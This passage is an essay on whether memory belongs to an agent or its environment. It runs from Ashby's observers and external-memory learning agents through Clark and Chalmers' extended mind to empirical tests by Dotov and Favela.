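Ashby gives two more familiar cases. In the first, a calculator produces a 1 if a certain point on its magnetic tape carries a plus and a 2 if it carries a minus, and the mark depends on whether an operator closed a switch ten minutes earlier. An observer who can read the tape doesn't need to mention the switch, but one who can't read it does, and will say that the machine has memory. In the second, Ashby is visiting a friend when a car goes past, and the friend's dog rushes into a corner and cringes. The behaviour makes no sense to Ashby until the friend tells him that a car ran the dog over six months earlier.

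Ashby concludes that memory is "a relation between a system and an observer" rather than wholly a property of the system, and that it changes with what the observer can see. He warns against thinking that a dog has a memory in the way it might have a patch of black hair, because people who think so may look for the thing and be surprised by its odd properties.

### Reaching into the box

Ashby is right that the two descriptions differ. But Z is in the same state whoever is watching, and an observer who could reach into the box would find that Observer One's rule is better. Suppose she sets Z to y by hand when the previous input was not μ. At the next α, B appears. Observer One's rule predicts this and Observer Two's does not. In the same way, someone could change the mark on the calculator's tape with a magnet. Observer Two could fix his rule by adding the magnet to the history he tracks,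 but he would need another addition for every new way of altering the tape, while Observer One's rule would need no change.

The rules also differ when the connection between past and present is unreliable. Suppose the tape gets the wrong mark one time in ten. An observer who knows the mark can still predict the calculator's next output with certainty, and learning about the switch wouldn't improve the prediction. An observer who knows only about the switch will be wrong one time in ten, and could do better by reading the tape. The output is conditionally independent of the switch given the tape, but not of the tape given the switch. This asymmetry doesn't depend on the observer, and it shows that the past affects the present output through the tape.

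So the observer affects whether an explanation has to mention the past, but not whether the system contains a state that past events changed and that affects what happens next. Ashby's wording leaves room for this, since he calls memory in the brain only "partly objective". His warning about the dog is reasonable if it means that nobody should expect to find a separate part that holds only the memory of the car. The change may be spread over a large part of the brain that also has other functions. Even so, something inside this dog must differ from what is inside a dog that no car ever hit, or nothing would explain why only this one cringes.

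His remark that memory is more like a "coding" than a thing points to a limit on what Observer One knows. A plus on the tape records a closed switch only because of how someone wired the calculator. If an engineer reversed the wiring, a plus would record an open switch. Observer One can predict the output from the plus without learning that there was a switch, so she may know everything about the tape's present state without knowing what it is a memory of. To find that out, she needs some of the history that Observer Two relies on.

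Ashby's argument leaves open whether Z belongs to the agent. An observer could treat A as the agent and Z as part of its surroundings, or treat A and Z together as the agent. Theorists of learning machines can describe both options precisely.

### Moving memory across the line

Take an agent that keeps an internal state and updates it at each step, as in the loop of Dong and colleagues. Let $m_t$ be what its memory holds when the observation $o_t$ arrives, namely its previous state and its last action. The update rule and the policy together give the probability $q(a_t, m_{t+1} \mid o_t, m_t)$ that the agent takes the action $a_t$ and leaves $m_{t+1}$ in memory. The environment then returns the next observation with probability $\rho(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$, where $h_t$ is the history of observations and ordinary actions. From a given starting point, the probability of a whole run is

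$$\prod_t q(a_t, m_{t+1} \mid o_t, m_t)\,\rho(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t).$$

Now count the memory as part of the environment. The agent that remains is smaller. It observes the pair $(o_t, m_t)$ and takes a double action $(a_t, m_{t+1})$, acting on the world and writing to the store at the same time. It has no internal state, so its policy is memoryless, which means that it chooses only from its present input. That policy is $q$, exactly as before. The environment is larger, because it now includes a store that gives back whatever the agent last wrote:

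$$\tilde\rho(o_{t+1}, m' \mid h_t, a_t, m_{t+1}) = \begin{cases} \rho(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t) & \text{if } m' = m_{t+1}, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Multiplying $q$ by $\tilde\rho$ at each step gives the same product, so every run has the same probability under both descriptions. No record of what the agent observed, did and stored could show which description is correct.

The regrouping shows that calling an agent "memoryless" makes sense only if we say where its boundary is. It doesn't prove Simon right that memory is part of the environment, because the same argument would apply to any part of an agent that an observer can describe as a variable. An observer could use it to move a knee out of the agent, or a chalk mark on a tree into it.

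The equivalence holds only if writing to memory takes no time and the store returns exactly what the agent wrote. Both assumptions can fail in practice.

### Teaching a cart to use one bit

*Learning Policies with External Memory* (Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, 1999) describes learning agents built on this plan. It compares the idea to making a grocery list or leaving a book by the door to avoid forgetting it. A person who does this changes what she perceives later, so she can do the right thing without having to remember.

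In one of their problems, a cart has to drive along a line of five locations from the unloading point to the loading point and back. It can't detect whether it is carrying a load, so the places in between look the same in both directions. A fixed rule based only on what the cart observes there would always send it the same way, so it would never complete the round trip. One bit of memory solves the problem. The cart sets the bit at the unloading point and drives right while it is set, then clears it at the loading point and drives left.

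Peshkin and colleagues describe the whole agent as the memory bits plus a learning agent that reads and writes them. They call the bits external memory but also count them as part of the agent. The two usages are consistent because the bits are outside the component that learns but inside the complete system that drives the cart. With enough bits, the best memoryless policy for the learning component makes the whole system behave as well as possible.

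They considered two ways of letting the cart write to its memory. The first combines every movement with every possible setting of the memory, so writing takes no extra time. This matches the equations above exactly, but the number of actions doubles with each bit, so two movements and three bits already give 16 actions. The second, which they usually preferred, adds separate actions for changing a bit. This keeps the number of actions small, but each write takes at least one step, so the cart no longer behaves exactly like an agent whose memory updates by itself. They suggest partly correcting for this by not counting those steps as a delay to the reward during learning.

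The cart could learn to use its memory bit. Peshkin and colleagues ran two learning methods, SARSA and VAPS, 50 times each, with 1,000 trials per run. Most runs settled on the optimal nine-step trip, though a few reached it and then got worse. A harder version added a second loading point, where the cart would pick up the wrong load and be punished. VAPS still came close to the best policy every time, but SARSA did not. SARSA penalized all the choices leading up to the mistake equally, including good ones, while VAPS penalized the bad choice more.

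*The act of remembering* (2020) reports less success with the same kind of memory. In its test problem, one useful thing to record is whether gravity is on or off. Neither of two standard learning methods, Q-learning and actor-critic, could consistently solve the problem with a single memory bit. One reason the paper gives is that such a memory is too flexible. The agent can write anything, whatever has actually happened, and so completely change what it believes about its situation. Learning can then become unstable, because the agent has to learn what its memory means while it is still changing how it writes to it.

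This difference between the two descriptions doesn't show in the equations, which compare finished policies. A finished policy behaves the same wherever the observer puts the memory. While the agent is still learning, it matters whether writing to memory happens to it or is an action it has to choose. By Sutton and Barto's test of control, a bit that the cart can set as it pleases qualifies better as part of the agent than a person's memory of a bog does, but that control also makes the bit less useful as a memory.

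### The past in a moving body

In the title of a paper, Izquierdo and Di Paolo ask whether an embodied system is ever purely reactive. A reactive controller's output depends only on its present input. The equations above make any controller reactive by moving its memory outside it, but Izquierdo and Di Paolo's question is about a controller that never had a memory.

A small robot with a bumper follows two rules. It turns 90 degrees to the right if something touches the bumper, and otherwise it drives forward. Its controller stores nothing, but the robot's direction depends on how many times it has bumped into something. Two identical robots in the same part of the room, with nothing touching either, may therefore drive in opposite directions because their bodies are facing different ways, even though their controllers are doing the same thing.

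Ashby's two observers would disagree about this robot as they did about the box. An observer who can see which way the robot faces can predict where it will go next without knowing its history, but one who sees only a dot on a map and a list of bumps has to count the bumps. An observer who calls the controller the agent will say that the agent is reactive, while one who calls the whole robot the agent will say that its heading stores information about its past.

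Almost any physical agent will be like this, since a body has a position and usually a speed, and both depend on what it did before. A controller can be purely reactive, but it is hard to see how a moving body could be. Still, bodies can't replace memory in general, because a body keeps only the part of the past that its mechanics preserve, and only what the sensors pick up can guide the next action. Peshkin and colleagues' cart also carries its past, because the load is either on it or not, but the controller can't detect the load and so can't use it. With a spring that sagged under the weight and a sensor on the spring, the cart could do without the bit.

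### When the environment can write to memory

So far, the store has returned exactly what the agent wrote. But real memories are physical, so things other than the agent can change them. Suppose something in the cart's surroundings flips its bit one time in ten, and the cart is equally likely to be loaded or empty when it checks. The bit then carries only about half a bit of information about the load, as the careless friend's note did about the coin. The cart's designer would have to treat the bit as evidence about what happened earlier, just as a sensor reading is evidence about what is happening now.

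In the equations, the store would return a value other than $m_{t+1}$ with some probability that the agent doesn't control. That probability has to belong to either the agent or the environment, and the environment is the natural place for it. An observer therefore has a reason to count an unreliable store as part of the environment that doesn't apply to a perfect one.

The designer could protect the cart by storing the bit three times and taking a majority vote. If the errors are independent, the vote goes wrong only about 2.8% of the time. Voting doesn't help if whatever flips one copy tends to flip them all. The voting rule is also stored in the machine, and something could alter it.

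In 2012, Orseau and Ring took up the problem of memory that the environment can alter. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, cite their work as extending AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer could run, to an embedded form. An embedded agent in this sense exists within its environment and is part of it, which differs from embedded cognition. Lewandowski and colleagues cite Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) when they note that theorists usually leave out of their problems the fact that an agent is part of its environment.

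Agents can be embedded to different degrees. Christov-Moore and colleagues call an agent "sensitive" to a state of the environment if that state changes how the agent's sensors, policy or actuators work. By this definition, an ordinary simulated learner is sensitive to some extent, because the rewards it receives change its policy. But usually nothing in the simulation can change its learning algorithm or its set of possible actions. An agent that has to collect some resource to keep its eyesight sharp is more embedded. Living things are the most embedded, because physical events can rearrange any part of them.

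If learning counts as sensitivity, then the environment has altered every memory of an outside event. Falling into a bog changes a walker's brain, and so does a blow to the head from a falling branch, but we call the first change learning and the second damage. The environment caused both, so the difference seems to lie in how it caused them. The bog affected her memory through her senses and in a form she can use later, while the branch bypassed her senses.

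### Agents made of the same cells as their world

Lewandowski and colleagues precisely define an agent made of the same material as its surroundings. One of their examples is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of squares that are each black or white. At every step, each square updates by the same rule, which depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. The grid can simulate any computer program, so a pattern in it could work as an agent.

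Because the rule is local, influences travel slowly. To predict one square a single step ahead, an observer needs to know that square and the eight around it. For two steps she needs the surrounding 24, and for ten steps the surrounding 440. Similarly, a larger patch of squares and a border around it determine what the patch will look like after a given number of steps, and nothing further away can affect it in that time.

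An agent in such a world consists of three groups of squares, which hold its input, its output and its internal state. One function computes the output from the input and the internal state, and another computes the next internal state. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if, for some number of steps, the border around the internal squares coincides with the input squares, the pattern is equivalent to an agent with an internal state interacting with an environment it can only partly observe. This is the ordinary picture of a learning agent, but here it follows from a condition on the grid. Memory is part of the agent when everything that can affect it within those steps must come through the input.

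Under this condition, even outside damage to the agent's memory counts as observation. Suppose a stray pattern drifts across the grid, hits the agent's patch from the side and flips one of its memory squares. The pattern had to cross the border to get there. If the observer counted that part of the border as input, the collision was an observation, however destructive. If she didn't, the condition fails and she has drawn the line in the wrong place. The formalism therefore treats the bog and the falling branch alike, since both reach the brain by crossing its border.

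It also doesn't pick out a single patch. An observer who includes more squares in the internal state gets a different border and a different agent. The question of why these choices depend on the observer goes beyond memory.

Whichever patch she chooses, however, the number of internal states strictly limits what the agent can do. Three squares that are each black or white have eight possible states. Suppose an agent made of these squares has to watch four black or white signals and then repeat them in order. There are 16 possible sequences, so at least two of them must leave the agent in the same state. It will then give the same answer to both if the inputs that follow are the same. An embedded agent has fewer possible states than the environment that contains it, and Lewandowski and colleagues prove that its capacity can't exceed what its finite internal state allows, so there are always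 patterns of input and output it can't produce.

Because of this limit, an agent's capacity depends on which memory the observer counts as part of it. If an observer follows Simon and counts the three squares as environment, the remaining agent has no internal states, and the store limits how far it can repeat the signals. Counting more squares as part of the agent raises its capacity only because the observer is now describing a bigger agent, and the capacity of the whole pattern doesn't change.

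Lewandowski and colleagues also propose a measure of how well an agent uses its past, which they call interactivity. It relies on algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given sequence. If $b$ stands for the agent's inputs and outputs, its interactivity is

$$K(b_{\text{future}}) - K(b_{\text{future}} \mid b_{\text{past}}),$$

the amount by which knowing the past shortens the description of the future. An agent that repeats one action for ever scores close to zero, because its future is easy to describe anyway. One that acts at random also scores close to zero, since its past is no help. The score is high when behaviour is complicated but follows from what came before. They prove that the highest score an agent can reach depends on its capacity.

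No program can calculate the exact value in general, so in their experiment they used prediction errors instead. The score was how much smaller the errors were for a predictor that kept learning than for a copy with frozen parameters. The agent observed only its own actions, so its whole environment was what it had just written, much like the external store in the relabelled equations. Agents whose policy was a deep linear network kept their scores high by producing a slowly changing wave of actions that only the learning predictor could follow. Adding layers raised the score a good deal, and widening them raised it slightly. Agents with a standard nonlinear network collapsed and produced actions with no predictable pattern.

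The results come from one artificial task and mainly concern which networks can keep learning. But the task contains two records of the past, and they affect the score differently. The agent observes its last action but not the predictor's parameters, which hold what the predictor has learned from earlier actions. If the parameters stop changing, the score is zero by definition, even though the agent can still see what it has just done.

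## Can a notebook be part of the agent that uses it?

Simon treated long-term memory as part of the environment because it works like the things a person finds around her. If the two are alike, an observer could instead keep memory inside the agent and count some of the outside things as part of the agent too. Clark and Chalmers (1998) do this with a notebook in *The extended mind*. An observer could relabel a knee or a signpost just as easily, so Clark and Chalmers need a reason to include the notebook in particular.

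Their argument has two parts, as the philosopher Brie Gertler points out. The first is about processing, such as working something out with a calculator. The second, which she finds more contentious, is about particular beliefs.

### Turning a shape on a screen

In the computer game Tetris, the player has to fit falling shapes into gaps. To see whether a shape fits, she can turn it in her imagination or press a button that turns it on the screen. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated in 1994 that a quarter turn takes about a second in the imagination and about three tenths of a second on the screen, including two tenths to select the button. They found that players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits, before they have decided where to put it. They called this an epistemic action, one that changes the world to make a mental task easier.

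Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the computer does. They think her use of the implant would clearly be part of her thinking. The button does the same job, and the only difference they can see is that it lies outside her head. They argue that this difference alone can't rule out the button, because the dispute is about whether thinking can happen outside the head. Their general rule, which philosophers call the parity principle, is that a process in the world is part of thinking if we would readily call it part of thinking when it happened in the head.

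The principle suggests an answer to the bakery example, in which a bakery does a kitchen's job without being part of the kitchen. A kitchen is a place, so location decides what belongs to it, but Clark and Chalmers deny that location decides what belongs to a mind. However, applying the principle requires first deciding whether using the implant counts as thinking, and people may disagree about that. A watch sewn under the skin of someone's wrist would still be something she consults. Anyone who sees the implant the same way can treat it and the button alike by counting neither as thinking.

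### Inga and Otto

The second part of the argument concerns two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga thinks for a moment, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere, in which he writes down what he learns. He looks up the museum, reads that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. The argument goes like this:

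1. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it.
2. This was a belief because of its role. The information was there when she needed it and, together with her wish to see the exhibition, it explains where she went.
3. The entry in Otto's notebook plays the same role for him.
4. Being inside or outside the skin makes no difference in itself to whether something is a belief.
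5. So Otto also believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up, and part of that belief was in his notebook.

The second premise expresses functionalism, the view that a state is a belief because of what it does, not what it is made of. Critics mostly attack the third premise. They can say that until Otto opened the notebook, he believed only that it contained the address. Clark and Chalmers reply that this adds "one step too many" to the explanation of nearly everything he does. The notebook is always there for Otto, so mentioning it each time is as pointless as explaining Inga's walk by her beliefs about her memory.

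But the extra step of citing Otto's belief that the address is in his notebook is sometimes useful. If he leaves the notebook on a bus, that belief explains why he rings the bus company. Inga never has to go looking for her memory like this. The shorter explanation is enough when Otto has the notebook with him, but we need the longer one when he doesn't.

Clark and Chalmers also describe a twin who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake, and so walks there. They conclude that the two men have different beliefs and that the difference lies in the notebooks. Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge had already argued that what a thought is about can depend on the thinker's surroundings, mainly past ones. The twins in their cases behave identically even though their thoughts are about different things, whereas Otto and his twin walk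 to different streets.

That contrast shows that the notebook affects Otto's behaviour now, just as a signpost can affect a hiker's. Two physically identical hikers will take different paths if their signs point in different directions, but neither sign is a hiker's belief. Clark and Chalmers therefore have to rely on how Otto uses the notebook to distinguish it from the signs.

They also extend the argument from Otto's beliefs to Otto himself. Most of what a person believes is not in her mind at any given moment, yet it seems to be part of who she is. They suggest that if Otto's notebook entries are beliefs of this kind, Otto is a system made up of an organism and a notebook, and interfering with the notebook may sometimes be as serious as interfering with him. But burning the notebook could do him terrible harm even if it isn't part of him, just as stealing a diabetic's insulin would. Rupert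 (2004) reports in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* that Clark himself sometimes resists extending the self, partly because he worries about agency and moral responsibility.

### Four conditions

Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's case. The notebook is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant. He can easily get information from it. He automatically endorses an entry when he reads it. He also consciously endorsed the entry in the past, which is why it is there.

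They consider the first three crucial and leave the fourth open, because someone might acquire a belief through subliminal perception or memory tampering. The fourth also makes belief depend on history. An observer who knew everything about how Otto and the notebook work today could still be unable to tell whether Otto had endorsed an entry or a forger had added it.

Here is how some of the resources discussed so far do on the four conditions:

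| Resource | Constantly relied on? | Easy to get at? | Automatically endorsed? | Endorsed in the past? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inga's memory | Yes | Usually | Yes | Usually |
| Otto's notebook | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| The walker's chalk cross | No, only at one fork | Yes, at the fork | Yes, if she recognises it | Yes |
| Directory enquiries | Yes, for phone numbers | Yes | Yes | No |

Clark and Chalmers answer several attempts to find a deeper difference between Otto and Inga. One objection is that someone could steal the notebook, and they reply that a surgeon could also alter Inga's brain, or she could drink too much. Another is that Otto doesn't take the notebook into the shower, and they reply that nobody says Inga loses her beliefs when she falls asleep. A third is that reading is slower than remembering. They reply with the example of Lucy, who has a poor connection to her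 own memory but still believes what she can retrieve from it.

Otto also needs his eyes to read the notebook. Clark and Chalmers reply that calling this perception assumes that the notebook is outside him. If he and the notebook form one system, reading is a flow of information within that system. They add that the robot in the film *The Terminator* sees its memories displayed in front of it, and we still call them memories.

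These replies work against each difference taken alone, but the differences could still matter together, and Otto's notebook combines all of them. Clark and Chalmers think Otto's case is clear, though they accept that other cases will be unclear, and that the answer in those may be indeterminate or may depend on the standards of whoever is asking.

### Does Otto know every phone number?

The last row of the table comes from Rupert. Otto can ring directory enquiries at any time, and he believes whatever number the operator gives him. The first three conditions then imply that he already has a true belief about the number of everyone in the directory, including people he has never heard of, which Rupert thinks is absurd.

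The fourth condition would exclude the strangers' numbers, since Otto has never endorsed them. But conscious endorsement happens inside the organism. If an entry can become a belief only when Otto consciously endorses it, the organism has a special status, and Clark and Chalmers wanted to deny that the skin marks such a difference. Rupert admits that they could accept this status, because a belief could still have parts outside the skin. But he then finds it more natural to say that Otto uses the notebook.

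Two other proposed conditions don't solve the problem. Clark had suggested that an outside store might need to be tailored to the person, but Rupert replies that a king who ordered his subjects to compile a phone directory for him wouldn't know the numbers as a result. William Lycan suggested that the person might have to be causally responsible for the record, but someone can create an enormous database with a single keystroke without understanding anything in it.

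This is a serious problem for the claim about beliefs. It doesn't affect the Tetris example, because a player doesn't have to endorse a rotation for it to help her see whether a shape fits. So someone could accept that thinking sometimes extends beyond the head and still deny that Otto has beliefs in his notebook.

### Keeping thought inside the organism

To illustrate the embedded view, which he prefers, Rupert gives the example of a man who wants to speak to his best friend, the only other living thing in the room. The man could compare everything he sees with a detailed memory of his friend's face, but it's easier to look for signs of life. A fact about the room saves him work, but that gives us no reason to call the room part of his thinking.

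Defenders of extended cognition sometimes say that the surroundings must be part of thinking because we can't understand thinking without them. Rupert replies that nobody can fully understand Nazi Germany's invasion of Poland without knowing about the German economy in the 1920s, but that economy was not part of the invasion. If both views explain the same behaviour, he thinks we should choose the embedded one because it changes less of what we already believe about the mind. Clark and Chalmers preferred the extended view because it explains each of Otto's actions more simply. We can't use Otto's behaviour to decide which of these reasons should count for more.

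Clark and Chalmers claim that a notion of belief broad enough to cover Otto would be deeper and more useful in explanation. This claim is easier to check, and Rupert tests it against findings from the psychology of memory. He argues that notebooks lack features that make human memory interesting to psychologists.

One difference between human memory and a notebook is negative transfer, in which old learning interferes with new. Suppose you learn a list of married couples, including John and Sally. You then hear that everyone has divorced and remarried, and that John is now with Mary. People learn the new couples more slowly than they would learn a list of entirely new names, because the old pairings get in the way. Someone who writes down both lists doesn't have this problem, since she can put the first one aside.

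Another is the generation effect. Samuel Bobrow and Gordon Bower (1969) gave one group sentences such as "The cow chased the ball" and had another group make up their own sentences linking the same words. The second group did better when they later heard "cow" and had to supply "ball". But making up a notebook entry yourself doesn't make it easier to find. Rupert doesn't report any experiments with notebooks here, but their result is hard to doubt.

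He concludes that memory and notebooks are different kinds of thing, and that a category broad enough for both would explain very little. This is a strong objection to anyone who hopes to find one set of laws for both, but a weaker one to Clark and Chalmers' everyday explanations. A psychologist studying how people learn word pairs should separate Inga's memory from Otto's notebook, but a friend who wants to know which street to meet Otto on only needs to know what the notebook says. This doesn't settle whether an outside record has the function of memory.

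### Martians in the library

Functionalists can reply that the negative transfer Rupert cites may be a quirk of human brains. A Martian whose memory didn't have it could still remember where a museum was, and part of the appeal of functionalism is that it lets us say this. On this reply, we should describe the role of memory coarsely enough to include Martians, and then Otto's notebook can qualify too.

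Mark Sprevak argued in 2009 that a description as coarse as that would count far more as part of the mind than Clark wants. His example is a Martian born with a library inside its body, full of facts in ink that it can look up but has never read. If the Martian believes those facts, then by parity a woman who walks into a public library believes everything in its books. Clark and Chalmers' conditions don't obviously block this conclusion. A Martian could often forget to check its inner library, or distrust some of what it read there, and still seem to have beliefs. If the conditions aren't necessary for a Martian's internal store, it would be unfair to impose them on a human's external one.

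Sprevak treats this as a problem for functionalism itself. A functionalist who makes the role more detailed may have to exclude the Martians along with the notebook. One who keeps it coarse seems committed to saying that the woman in the library believes what is in books she has never opened. The best way out is probably to deny that the Martian believes what is in the unopened books inside it. That seems reasonable to me only if we also explain what using a store adds, and the explanation would have to let Inga keep beliefs she hasn't thought about for years.

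### When the notebook is useful because it is different

John Sutton and Richard Menary defend extended cognition on different grounds. They think an outside resource can be part of cognition without resembling anything in the head, and they stress how different and complementary the two can be. For example, to multiply 347 by 28 on paper, you work out 8 × 347 = 2,776, write it down, work out 20 × 347 = 6,940, write that underneath and add them to get 9,716. The paper keeps the first product available while you work out the second, which many people's short-term memory can't do. Menary also stresses that people have to learn how to manipulate the symbols, including where to write a carried digit, and he counts the manipulation itself as part of the thinking.

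Clark and Chalmers had already allowed for this. They say that a child's brain may develop in ways that complement the tools she learns with, and they call language a complement to our inner states. On this approach, Rupert's evidence is no longer an objection, since the lack of interference between old and new entries is a good reason to keep a notebook.

But this approach makes it harder to say what doesn't count as part of thinking. The parity principle at least gave us a test, which was to imagine the process happening in the head and ask whether we would call it thinking. Ovens and ladders also complement what people can do by themselves, and a defender of the embedded view can agree that paper does something that memory does badly. Sutton and Menary answer one objection to extended cognition, but they still need a reason to call the paper part of thinking.

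### The pencil that thought 2 + 2 = 4

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa think that arguments for extended cognition rest on a simple mistake, which they call the coupling-constitution fallacy. The mistake is to infer that something is part of a thinker, or of her thinking, from its causal connection to her. By the same reasoning, fuel would be part of a car. Clark (2006) begins his reply by quoting their joke about the fallacy, in which they ask why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 and answer, on Clark's behalf, that it was coupled to the mathematician.

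The joke doesn't quite refute the claim about Otto, which is that his notebook helps to make up his belief. The notebook doesn't have to believe anything for that to be true, just as a single nerve cell in the mathematician's brain is part of her even though it doesn't think that 2 + 2 = 4. Clark and Chalmers also rely on the notebook's role as well as its connection to Otto.

Some of what they say does invite the charge. They describe a person and an outside object that affect each other as a coupled system, which we can see as a cognitive system in its own right. They add that removing the object makes the system perform worse, just as removing part of the brain would. But removing the oxygen from the room would also make it perform worse, so the drop in performance doesn't show that the object is part of the cognitive system.

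In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa propose that cognition consists of certain kinds of causal process that involve underived content. On this view, a memory's content is underived because it doesn't come from anyone's conventions. The words in Otto's notebook have derived content, since they are about 53rd Street only because of how English speakers use them. Adams and Aizawa support the proposal with comparisons to physics and chemistry and with psychological laws, including laws of memory and Weber's law. Weber's law says that the smallest difference a person can notice is a fixed fraction of the starting amount. If she can just tell 100 grams from 102, she will need about 204 to notice a change from 200.

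A defender can point out that people often think in words. If Inga mutters "53rd Street" to herself all the way to the museum, the words have conventional meanings, but they seem to be part of how she keeps the address in mind. Adams and Aizawa could answer that something with underived content must lie behind the words. But then only some of the process needs underived content, and Otto's brain can supply that while the notebook supplies the rest. Another problem for Adams and Aizawa is that there is no agreed account of how a brain state gets its content.

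Adams and Aizawa acknowledge that psychologists have no well-established theory of what is cognitive. They accept that extended thinking is logically possible but deny that there are any actual cases, according to Piredda (2017) in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*.

### Changing the entry, changing the task

An experiment might show whether something is part of a system or only a cause of what the system does. The philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test for the parts of mechanisms, called mutual manipulability, in 2007, and David Kaplan applied it to the boundaries of cognition in 2012. Under this test, changing a part should change the behaviour of the whole, and changing what the whole is doing should change the part.

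For example, damage to the hippocampus makes it harder to form new memories, and giving someone a suitable memory task changes the activity in her hippocampus. Stopping her heart would also stop her from forming memories, but giving her a list of words to learn barely changes how her heart pumps. By this test, the hippocampus is part of the mechanism for memory, while the heart keeps that mechanism going.

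In Otto's case, let $N$ be the state of the notebook, $B$ his behaviour and $T$ the task we give him. Writing $\mathrm{do}$ for a change that an experimenter makes from outside, the two halves of the test are

$$P(B \mid \mathrm{do}(N=n)) \neq P(B \mid \mathrm{do}(N=n')),$$

$$P(N \mid \mathrm{do}(T=t)) \neq P(N \mid \mathrm{do}(T=t')).$$

The notebook affects what Otto does. If we change "53rd" to "51st" in it while he is asleep, he will walk to the wrong street. Otto also affects how the notebook is used and what it contains. If we tell him that the exhibition is cancelled and ask him to ring his sister, he will turn to a different page, and if she has moved house he will write down her new address.

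Whether Otto's notebook passes therefore depends on which of its states we record. If we record the open page or the list of entries, it passes. If we record only the ink of "53rd Street", it fails, because the ink stays the same whichever errand he is on. If we count the entry's change from unread to read, it passes, but so does the signpost in the forest, because covering the signpost can send the walker the wrong way, and sending her to a village instead of the hut changes which arm she reads. The notebook has a better claim than the signpost because Otto writes in it, but the walker also makes her own chalk marks.

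Beate Krickel has objected that mutual manipulability makes extended cognition trivially true. Suppose someone in a memory experiment answers by pressing a key. If we disconnect the key, her answers stop, and if we change the words she has to remember, she presses it at different times. Mutual manipulability would then count the key as part of her memory, which is an odd conclusion. Krickel suggests adding the condition that a genuine part must not be specific to the one behaviour under study. Otto's notebook does better than the key on this condition, since he uses it for the museum, his sister and much else, but a general-purpose keyboard would also do quite well.

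Using the test to find an outer boundary is also a problem, because it applies to things we already take to be inside the mechanism. Craver meant it to show which of those things matter to what the mechanism does. In Otto's case, we are trying to find out whether the notebook is inside at all. The same results show changes in a part if we take the whole to be Otto and his notebook, or two things affecting each other if we take it to be Otto alone.

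### A mouse that stops working properly

Dotov, Nie and Chemero (2010), in *A Demonstration of the Transition from Ready-to-Hand to Unready-to-Hand*, looked for evidence in how people move. They started from Martin Heidegger's observation that someone hammering smoothly attends to her work and hardly notices the hammer. If the hammer is too heavy or a nail bends, her attention shifts to the tools. Dotov and colleagues take this to suggest that a tool is part of the person's cognitive system while it works well and stops being part of it when it malfunctions.

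In the first experiment, six students used a computer mouse to herd a dot that kept moving away from the pointer, while counting backwards aloud in threes. Each student did six one-minute trials. About halfway through each trial, the pointer jumped around at random near its proper position for three seconds, then went back to normal. The researchers recorded each student's hand movements using a marker on the hand.

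Dotov and colleagues wanted to know whether fluctuations in the hand's acceleration were related over long stretches of time. To measure this, they added up the fluctuations to get a running total $y_k$, divided it into windows of $n$ measurements, and fitted a straight line $\hat{y}_k$ in each window. The typical distance from the line is

$$F(n) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}(y_k-\hat{y}_k)^2},$$

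where $N$ is the number of measurements. Often $F(n)$ grows roughly as $n^{\alpha}$. If the fluctuations are unrelated, $\alpha$ is 0.5, so a window four times as long gives a distance twice as large. In "pink" noise, where fluctuations at different time scales are related in a particular way, $\alpha$ is 1 and the distance is four times as large. Some researchers argue that values near 1 show that the components of a system are continually changing how one another behave, so that no component has a fixed job of its own.

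The students' average $\alpha$ fell to just above 0.5 while the mouse was malfunctioning and recovered afterwards, so the long-range relation weakened during the malfunction but didn't disappear. In the second experiment, the malfunction lasted six seconds and the measure was how fast people counted. The analysis left out four of the 13 participants, two who lost the dot and two who stopped counting and didn't resume. The other nine counted more slowly during the malfunction and then returned to their earlier speed.

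Dotov and colleagues conclude that the person and the mouse form one system when the mouse works properly. The counting results suggest that a faulty mouse takes up attention, although the researchers accept that other explanations are possible. The movement results are harder to interpret. During the malfunction, the computer added random jumps to the pointer, and people who correct random jumps may move more randomly whether or not the mouse is part of them. The analysis also used five-second stretches of movement, so every stretch that included the three-second malfunction also included at least two seconds of normal mouse use.

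The dot is a bigger problem for their conclusion. It responds to the pointer, and the student responds to the dot, so the dot is coupled to her hand about as closely as the mouse is. But she is trying to control the dot, and nobody has suggested that it is part of her. Since the hand's movements reflect the whole loop, a high $\alpha$ can't show that the system includes the mouse but not the dot.

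It also isn't obvious how the result would apply to Otto. *The Over-Extended Mind?* reports that defenders of extended cognition have required a tool to be transparent, meaning that a person can use it without actively thinking about what she is doing with it. The mouse meets this requirement when it works. Otto has to find the right page and read it, though after years of practice he may notice his notebook as little as the students noticed the mouse.

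### A rod and a vibrating torch

Favela, Amon and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical Evidence for Extended Cognitive Systems*, asked whether people can form a single system with tools that help them perceive. Their participants stood 76 centimetres from a doorway whose width varied from 40 to 75 centimetres and judged whether they could walk through comfortably. They made 16 judgments in each of three conditions: by sight, blindfolded with a wooden rod about 1.2 metres long, and blindfolded with an Enactive Torch, a handheld device that measures distance and vibrates more strongly on the wrist when a surface is near.

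In an earlier analysis of the same experiment, Favela and others found that people placed the boundary between passable and impassable doorways in about the same place in all three conditions. The two tools together led to more accurate judgments than sight, although people felt less confident when using them.

The 2021 analysis covered the side-to-side hand movements of 19 of the 27 participants over the first ten seconds or so of each trial. It used the same kind of measure as the mouse experiment, here called $H$. A value of 0.5 again means unrelated fluctuations, 1 means pink noise, and 1.5 means a random walk, where each position is a small random step from the last. The average was 1.29 with the rod and 1.27 with the torch. Favela and colleagues found that $H$ didn't vary significantly with the tool, the width of the doorway or what people decided. They interpret these values, about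 halfway between pink noise and a random walk, as signs of a healthy and adaptable single system.

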